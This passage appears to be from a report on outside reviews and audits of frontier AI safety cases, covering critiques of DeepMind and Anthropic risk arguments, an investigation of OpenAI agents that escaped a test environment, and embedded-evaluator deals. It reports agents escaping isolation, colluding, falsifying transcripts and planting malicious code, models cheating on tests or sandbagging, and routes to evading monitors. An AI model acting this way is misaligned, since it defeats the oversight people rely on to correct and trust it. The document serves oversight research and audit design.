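A count of incidents would provide information about how often safeguards fail in practice, which capability tests can't. To calculate a rate, officials would also need to know how much work the agents did and how many escapes nobody noticed. In November, Virkkunen was still waiting for complete information. Officials were analysing the companies' answers to the first requests, and she said a formal investigation could follow.

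## What outside reviews have found

Governments have published little about how sound developers' safety arguments are, though independent researchers have published more. One team used public documents to examine Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, a testing organisation reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with access to confidential material, and three investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident.

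### Reviewing DeepMind's case from public documents

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, describes how six people reviewed DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. Each worked on the review about one day a week for three months, for a total of about four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, which co-author Bloomfield had helped develop. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

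Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt a colleague's view. The reviewers found many of the problems at this stage and spent much of the remaining time working out how serious those problems were.

The reviewers then tried to establish exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but most of the argument concerns harm through scheming. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. This greatly affects the risk because some of those employees maintain software that billions of people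 use.

The next step was to describe the system that the safety case is about. DeepMind mainly tested the language model, but in use, other software gives the model instructions, memory and tools, monitors check its actions, and people approve its work. Barrett and colleagues divided such a system into eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them. The other components can make the model more dangerous than it looks in a test. For example, a model with memory can gradually learn about its surroundings over many sessions, but most of DeepMind's tests lasted only one session.

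The reviewers also worked out their own routes to severe harm. Some were indirect, such as a model weakening the software that would later monitor its successor. Others required neither stealth nor situational awareness. In one scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox and mistakenly gives it powerful credentials and unrestricted internet access. The agent would need to be good at hacking and long-term planning, and stealth would help. Three months after the review came out, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, although they had to get past its isolation themselves.

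The reviewers decided how rigorous the case should be using three factors that car makers also use: how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems were exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. They concluded that the case needed the most rigorous treatment, which in industries like aviation includes formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment. They found no numerical targets or formal hazard analysis in DeepMind's paper.

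Two reviewers then checked every step of the argument for defeaters. Their final list has 20, half of which DeepMind had already noted. Several of the new ones are reasons to doubt that a misaligned model needs both stealth and situational awareness to do severe harm. A model without situational awareness might find the facts it needs in its instructions, and a model without stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. DeepMind hadn't estimated how much risk remained from the doubts it had listed, or explained why that risk was acceptable.

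### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

DeepMind's case depends heavily on the claim that people under ordinary supervision can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. Its diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short paragraph drawing an analogy with human employees, so they looked for counter-examples.

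In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. The damage was so great because someone could change an important system and the ordinary checks missed the mistake. An AI with the same access might therefore need much less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

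The CrowdStrike outage alone refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind is mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. They show that a disastrous change can pass as normal work, but not how much skill an AI would need to make such a change on purpose without raising suspicion. The Société Générale trading scandal, which the reviewers mention only briefly, is a closer comparison because the trader concealed what he was doing.

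### What the test results support

The reviewers also asked how much more likely DeepMind's test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They thought numbers would be too subjective and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence, so they used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Ability | Claim about DeepMind's tasks | Claim about deployment |
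|---|---|---|
| Stealth | Moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth | Weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that matters in use |
| Situational awareness | Moderate support for the claim that it does not reliably find and remove the limits set in the tests | Weak support for the claim that it lacks the basic awareness that matters in use |

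The support is weaker for deployment because a model that knows a lot about its situation could still fail these tasks, for example if it gives up easily or uses tools badly.

Only two of the five stealth tests, covering tracks and evading a monitor, provided much support for DeepMind's claim. The models' poor results in the customer support test could reflect bad planning as easily as a lack of stealth. The reviewers counted the other two tests as weak evidence against the claim. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

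The two people who graded the evidence said that grading made them examine it more carefully, but that the grades "were not directly useful". The grades seem more useful than that. A decision-maker could easily assume that moderate support for the claim about the tests is also moderate support for the claim about deployment, and the grades help prevent this mistake.

Finally, the reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion, not that harm will happen. One challenges DeepMind's use of the tests, partly because the company did nothing to rule out sandbagging. Another challenges its reliance on human oversight, since human overseers get tired, ignore repeated alerts and may come to trust the AI too much.

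The remaining objection is that no company can justify deploying such a system with product tests alone. DeepMind might update the model after testing it, or relax its oversight under commercial pressure. A model with access to the company's code might also tamper with the software used to test it. Better tests of stealth wouldn't settle these doubts, which are about what the company will do and whether its testing process is secure.

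### A research paper under a deployment standard

The reviewers judged DeepMind's paper as if the company had used it to decide on deployment, although they couldn't tell whether it had. DeepMind cited the safety case in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but later called its approach to these risks exploratory.

A research paper that proposes a method doesn't need a full list of hazards or a numerical estimate of the remaining risk, unless someone uses it as a sufficient reason to deploy a model. Barrett and colleagues say that the gaps in DeepMind's paper reflect the state of the field and aren't unique to the company. DeepMind was open to this criticism only because it published its argument, and they praise it for setting that argument out so clearly.

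The reviewers had limited contact with DeepMind. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material, such as a description of the system and its risk pathways. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing material that DeepMind might already have had.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

Reviewers with access to a company's internal records can check facts as well as reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI systems. From late August to late October 2025, it reviewed Bowman and colleagues' pilot assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

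Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, samples of data from its alignment tests, and some of its evidence about the models' ability to work autonomously. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and whether the model had any unusual abilities that METR didn't know about.

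METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first said the amount was negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

An outsider who could only test the finished model would probably not have discovered this. But METR also depended on Anthropic to look again and report what it found. METR interviewed one employee who hadn't seen the company's answers and noticed no substantial inconsistencies, a useful but limited check. It couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into different models.

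METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, and that each of the nine routes to catastrophe in Anthropic's report added little risk. They disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might still act on simple misaligned motives without writing them down, or recognise a test without mentioning it. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion, but METR didn't think a model of such limited ability posed a significant risk.

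An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant, and some of these were new. Anthropic had fixed or answered many of the problems in the draft, so the review also improved the argument.

### METR's second thoughts about Claude Opus 4.6

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but had more doubts about the evidence. METR received the report on 11 February and submitted its review to Anthropic for publication checks three weeks later. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions.

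METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. The value of the assessment depends heavily on this claim. In the earlier invented example, the probability of danger after a pass was about 1% if the claim was true and 4.7% if it was false. A reviewer who considers the two equally likely should put the probability at about 3%.

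METR doubted the assessment partly because the model might recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, so there might be more. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. METR warns that this isn't a rigorous comparison, because it used different software and checks for the two models.

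The other major objection concerned the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and scaffolding. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. It also thought a small staff survey could miss dangerous new abilities, and recommended more rigorous tests.

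METR agreed with the overall conclusion partly because people had been using the model for weeks after its release without major incidents. METR said that it would otherwise have been less confident. No test before release can provide this evidence about actual use, so Anthropic couldn't have had it when deciding whether to release the model. A few weeks without major incidents also do little to rule out rare failures, or a model that waits for a better opportunity to misbehave.

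Anthropic revised its report by 3 March, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR had objected, for example, that the report treated reinforcement learning as almost the only likely source of dangerous goals, although earlier stages of training might also produce them.

Private explanations resolved some other problems but could also raise new ones. Anthropic told METR that its secret sabotage experiments had methodological faults, and that Opus 4.6 would probably do worse at sabotage than the published results suggested. As a result, METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage work, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

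Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing this review but didn't, and METR only had to reword one minor point to protect confidential information. But where a company has a veto, the published reviews may be more favourable than the unpublished ones. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

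In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim, in its February Risk Report, that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. As before, METR received confidential material and updated its review to reflect changes in Anthropic's argument.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) began with an incident, the attack on Hugging Face, instead of a developer's argument. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra investigated it with Ryan Greenblatt, the sceptic about safety cases from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices in late July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They substantially revised their findings each time.

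The extra visits helped because OpenAI had at first given the reviewers only a selection of the records. They started with about 285 transcripts of what agents had done, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simpler search for agents that had used the agents' main message board.

The investigators could check whether this set was nearly complete because they also had a copy of the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Outside reviewers who receive only one set of records usually cannot make this check.

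The investigators had also agreed with OpenAI to answer only seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment or collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded whether the safeguards were effective, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The investigators thought the cyber classifiers, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they didn't test this.

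The three investigators had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment for the investigation.

The agents wrote more than a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attempt to plant malicious code without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The investigators checked what they could, but they say they often had to rely on the agents' judgement, and they expect other errors remain.

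Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis created a further problem, because it was one of the models under investigation. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also couldn't fully trust the original records, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. They found no larger tampering and thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule it out.

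OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. It allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, whereas the investigators' private report had included more than 100. It also gave feedback on emphasis and tone. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their findings, but this is relevant when judging the account's tone.

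According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a full investigation would involve tracing the behaviour to its causes in training and checking whether the developer's planned countermeasures would deal with them. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

### Which reviewers could judge risk

The table compares what the reviewers could check and which question this allowed them to answer.

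| Subject | What reviewers could check | What they lacked | Question they could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's scheming case | The published argument and test results | Details of how DeepMind used and supervised the model | Feasibility: do the tests establish that the model can't do the harm? |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The unredacted argument, some internal evidence and the company's answers | Independent confirmation of most answers | Risk: is the company's rating reasonable? |
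| The Hugging Face incident | Transcripts, messages and interviews with nine researchers | Evidence on safeguards, causes and other incidents | What happened in this case? |

Barrett and colleagues could judge whether DeepMind had proved its inability claim. They called some routes to harm plausible, but they couldn't estimate how likely harm was because they didn't have details about users, permissions and oversight. Their criticism doesn't imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

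METR could go further with Anthropic because it knew more about how the company used its models. For example, it knew that Anthropic monitored only about 10% of its activity in Claude Code, a coding tool, and recommended increasing this to nearly 100%. A monitor that catches 90% of the sabotage it sees would catch only 9% of all sabotage if it saw a randomly chosen tenth of the activity. A risk estimate should use the 9% figure, which can't be calculated from tests of the monitor alone.

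METR could assess only the risks that Anthropic's reports covered. During its first two reviews, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were not running on the contractors' platforms. Those reviews were about sabotage by the models themselves, so METR had little reason to ask about the classifiers, and its findings gave no assurance about biological weapons risks.

The investigators at OpenAI had the best evidence of how models behave when they have a real opportunity to do harm. Their findings are enough to refute a claim that the agents were isolated from one another. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same set of experiments, and the investigators' transcripts came almost entirely from those that had used the message board. To estimate how often agents behave this way, the investigators would also have needed to study the agents that never used the board and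 to know how often OpenAI ran similar experiments without an incident.

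## Who can audit a safety case

The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI worked from records the company supplied, answered only questions they had agreed on with the company, and let it remove confidential details from their account. An audit would leave fewer of these choices to the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information.

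OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm the company's claims or add evidence for them. These assessments are narrower than an audit, which also examines the company, for example how it decides whether to release a model and whether its staff follow the policies that its safety case relies on.

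Brundage used to lead OpenAI's work on policy research and readiness for artificial general intelligence. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), his organisation AVERI launched in January 2026 with this paper as its founding framework. His 47 co-authors include three people from METR, two from Apollo Research and one from Transluce. All three organisations agreed in November to assess OpenAI, so the proposal for more auditing comes partly from people who would do it.

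### Competence, independence and access

In 2025, testers from the American government centre now called CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. They then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. The testers knew both conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security, and a team with only one of those skills might have reported the flaws as harmless.

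Auditors of a safety case need a wide range of skills, because it includes claims about statistics, criminals and the company's management. Few organisations have all of these skills, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

To keep auditors independent, they want them to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, since an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

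How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Suppose a developer says its classifiers blocked 95% of dangerous requests in a test. An auditor with access to the model and classifiers can check this by rerunning the test requests or, better, by trying new requests that the developer hasn't seen. Neither side has to reveal very much. MINT quotes three Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The researchers expect this arrangement to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies.

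If the developer claims the service will cause little harm, the 95% figure is only one input to that claim, and most of the others come from the company's own records.

| What the developer claims | What an auditor needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The classifiers blocked 95% of dangerous requests in a test | The model, the classifiers and the test |
| The classifiers run on all traffic | Settings and logs for every platform, including those that only staff and contractors use |
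| Few people try to misuse the model | Usage data and records of banned accounts |
| There have been no serious incidents this year | Incident records, and private conversations with staff who might know of incidents that nobody recorded |
| Someone answers every serious alert within 30 minutes | Alert logs, staff rotas and an unannounced drill |

The auditor must also be able to choose which records to look at. Suppose that 2% of a service's traffic bypasses the classifiers because engineers configured one platform differently. An auditor who draws 150 sessions at random from all the traffic has about a 95% chance of finding at least one unfiltered session, but no chance if the company picks the 150 sessions from its main product. The contractors' platforms at Anthropic were a gap of this kind, though random sampling would have found it only if Anthropic had counted those platforms as traffic.

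Apollo Research, which studies scheming, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests couldn't have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model, including whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, as on the model itself.

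Investigators need even more access after an incident. According to The Decoder, METR thinks they should be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, get complete transcripts or the original environments, and interview staff.

### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion on very different grounds. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

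AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly concern the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI.

At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own claims, and assess risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to reach this level soon.

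At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditors make still fewer assumptions. At the highest level, they can rule out that the company is deceiving them about anything that matters. Nobody can yet do an audit at either level, for technical and organisational reasons, and the paper recommends research and early trials. One obstacle is that a company could train or run a model that its auditors never hear about. To rule this out, auditors would have to account for the company's computing power, and METR couldn't directly verify even the estimates that Anthropic gave it for particular models.

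On this scale, the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case wasn't an audit, because the reviewers worked from public documents. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports seem to fall around AAL-1, with some features of AAL-2. METR saw unredacted arguments and asked about the company's practices, but had to accept most of the answers. In its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey. Anthropic had summarised the results in the report and shared some of the underlying evidence with METR through other projects.

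An auditor at AAL-1 can reasonably confirm a feasibility claim, such as that a particular sandbox contained a particular model. A claim about actual risk depends on the whole company, so it seems to need at least AAL-2. The level describes only how well the auditors could check the claim, so auditors at AAL-2 might conclude with high confidence that a model is dangerous.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, review major changes such as a new model or a serious incident when they happen, and use automated monitoring for things that can change within days.

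METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows how long a broad review takes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The assessment covered the month ending 16 March, and METR published its report on 19 May. Two months is quick for a comparison of four companies, but readers in May still couldn't assume the report described the models those companies were then using.

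### Five kinds of auditor

No existing type of organisation has all three of the things an auditor needs.

| Candidate | What it can see | Who pays | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Models that developers agree to share, often before release | Taxpayers | What the government allows |
| Regulators | Whatever the law lets them demand | Taxpayers | What the law allows, with trade secrets removed |
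| Non-profit evaluators | What each agreement allows, which ranges from one test to access like an employee's | Donors, though developers often supply models and computing | Their findings after redactions, and sometimes only with the company's approval |
| Commercial auditors | What the contract allows | Usually the company under audit | What the contract allows |
| Academics | Mostly public products and documents | Universities and research funders | Almost anything, but with little confidential evidence to draw on |

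Government institutes can attract specialists and don't depend on developers for money, but AISI and CAISI need developers' consent for access, and politics can affect that access and what the institutes publish. A regulator can compel a company to answer, but its officials still need to know what to ask for, and the European Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

Academics have the most freedom to publish. Brundage and colleagues say that most third-party assessments today rely on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company left out bad results. They also recommend "safe harbors", which would legally protect people who audit or research AI safety in good faith, if auditors follow established practice.

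Non-profits have done most of the published reviews that used confidential material. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although it accepts access and free use of models from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. It can afford to refuse fees because it has other funding. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, about seven times CAISSI's yearly budget. But a donor-funded non-profit can still depend on companies for access. If it publishes something that a company strongly dislikes, the company may never give it access again.

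Commercial firms could probably grow fastest, and large ones have experience of auditing complicated organisations. But their clients pay them, so without oversight a company could hire whichever firm was least demanding. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

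### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies and pledged that Anthropic would give them employee-level access. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named a commercial firm, Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Anthropic pays for it directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two were already partners in a joint business group announced in December 2025. In an open letter, some evaluators objected to embedding anyone who does a lot of other business with the company being assessed, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

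The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much closer to the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

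These terms followed a negotiation. CNA notes an earlier Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

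1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
3. The third tier has access like an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's. By mid-October METR was the only evaluator in it.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The contractors' unfiltered access matters most on this subject. The reviewers need Anthropic's permission to publish, but the company said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

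Even METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. There are good reasons for each exclusion, but they limit what METR can conclude. If its staff can't read customers' conversations, they may have to rely on Anthropic's summaries to judge how often people attempt misuse, which is one of the main inputs to a risk estimate. If a future architecture let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, any safety case that depended on monitors reading its reasoning would be weaker, and METR might be unable to explain why.

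Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which rules out, for example, holding Anthropic shares or receiving Anthropic funding. METR seems to meet this condition, but Accenture does not seem to.

The team's size has also drawn criticism. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with what Anthropic's staff produce.

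He is right that six people can't read everything, but they don't always have to. A small team can learn a lot about a very large set of records from a random sample, as with the 150 sessions above. Sampling works for common failures, such as a monitor that isn't running on part of the traffic. It works badly for a single act of sabotage among millions of sessions. To find that, the team would depend on automated searches or on an employee who tells them where to look.

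METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November. The report describes the situation as of 15 July, so both reviews appeared more than three months after that date. Embedded staff may be able to shorten that delay, since they can start work before a report is finished.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The table gives the main terms. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some point in its training.

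| Assessor | Subject and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, with redactions of confidential information |
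| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and researchers | Findings, except results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to monitor and debug them | Internal models and systems | Some findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

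Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI is the closest to an audit of a safety case. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it can safely continue: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, that strong tests find no tendency to do so, that the model never tried to do so during internal use, and that someone would notice if it reasoned about doing so. Apollo will now check these claims at OpenAI.

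The four claims need different evidence. The first requires training data and reward records that nobody could reconstruct from the finished model. Apollo can investigate the second largely by testing models. The third is about what has already happened, so Apollo needs records of how employees used the models. A search of those records that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found an attempt, which depends on the fourth claim, about what the monitors can detect. If the monitors catch only half of all attempts, a clean record is much weaker evidence that there were none.

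*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

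A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. Apollo can't publish something based on what an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo may publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI attests to it. If neither happens, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits the assessment, without revealing that the monitor was off.

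METR will be able to set its own priorities within the training run and design further tests as it learns more. But the scope is narrow, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR assess its monitors, if the two can settle the scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will work on site to assess how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If the tests miss a whole class of behaviour, a model's good scores are weaker evidence that it is safe. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions.

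Goodfire's role looks least like an auditor's. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider that helps debug a training run and then assesses the result is partly assessing its own work.

### "Employee-like access"

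Critics quickly pointed out that none of this matches Altman's promise in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could use OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to speak to employees. When someone who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

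This matters a lot for checking a risk claim, and much less for checking a test score, because colleagues outside the approved group may know about a shortcut that never reached the incident log. An employee who wants to report a shortcut may also hesitate if the company will hear of the conversation. Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams.

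The strongest complaints came from three safety researchers who had been closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He worries that the dismissals, justified or not, will make other employees more cautious with outsiders. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators, and he called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The three researchers had reason to be angry with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main point.

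Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though he considers checking this an embedded evaluator's main job. This is probably the most serious omission for a safety case, because the July attack happened while OpenAI wasn't using its product safeguards.

Punto Informatico reported that OpenAI's September plans listed four kinds of outside assessment: safety cases during training, internal use and public release; critical safeguards; dangerous capabilities; and serious misalignment incidents. The November agreements are narrower, covering parts of the first two. Transluce will see safety case documents, but its role doesn't include judging whether a whole safety case justifies running a model.

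OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns, so that the industry can develop good practice. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking the key safety claims.

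The first part of the reply is true, but the lack of a standard could explain only why two companies' arrangements differ, not why OpenAI's fell short of what Altman had said two months earlier. It is also a weaker explanation because METR and Apollo had both published proposals by mid-October, and Anthropic had already given METR much of what OpenAI withheld.

A better defence of the pilots is that a narrow question can get a thorough answer. Apollo's six people will have 24 person-months to examine four claims if they all work full time, six times as much as the reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case had. Short engagements can also be useful. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. They might have found fewer if they had been given full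 access to Slack but no particular question.

Outside review of this kind improves individual pieces of evidence, but it can't support an overall verdict on risk because the company chose which pieces outsiders would examine. The follow-up with Transluce and the second METR assessment will show whether outsiders get deeper access. It would be a substantial change if OpenAI agreed to let someone check its safeguards as they run, on all its traffic.

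### Who may audit, and who must allow it

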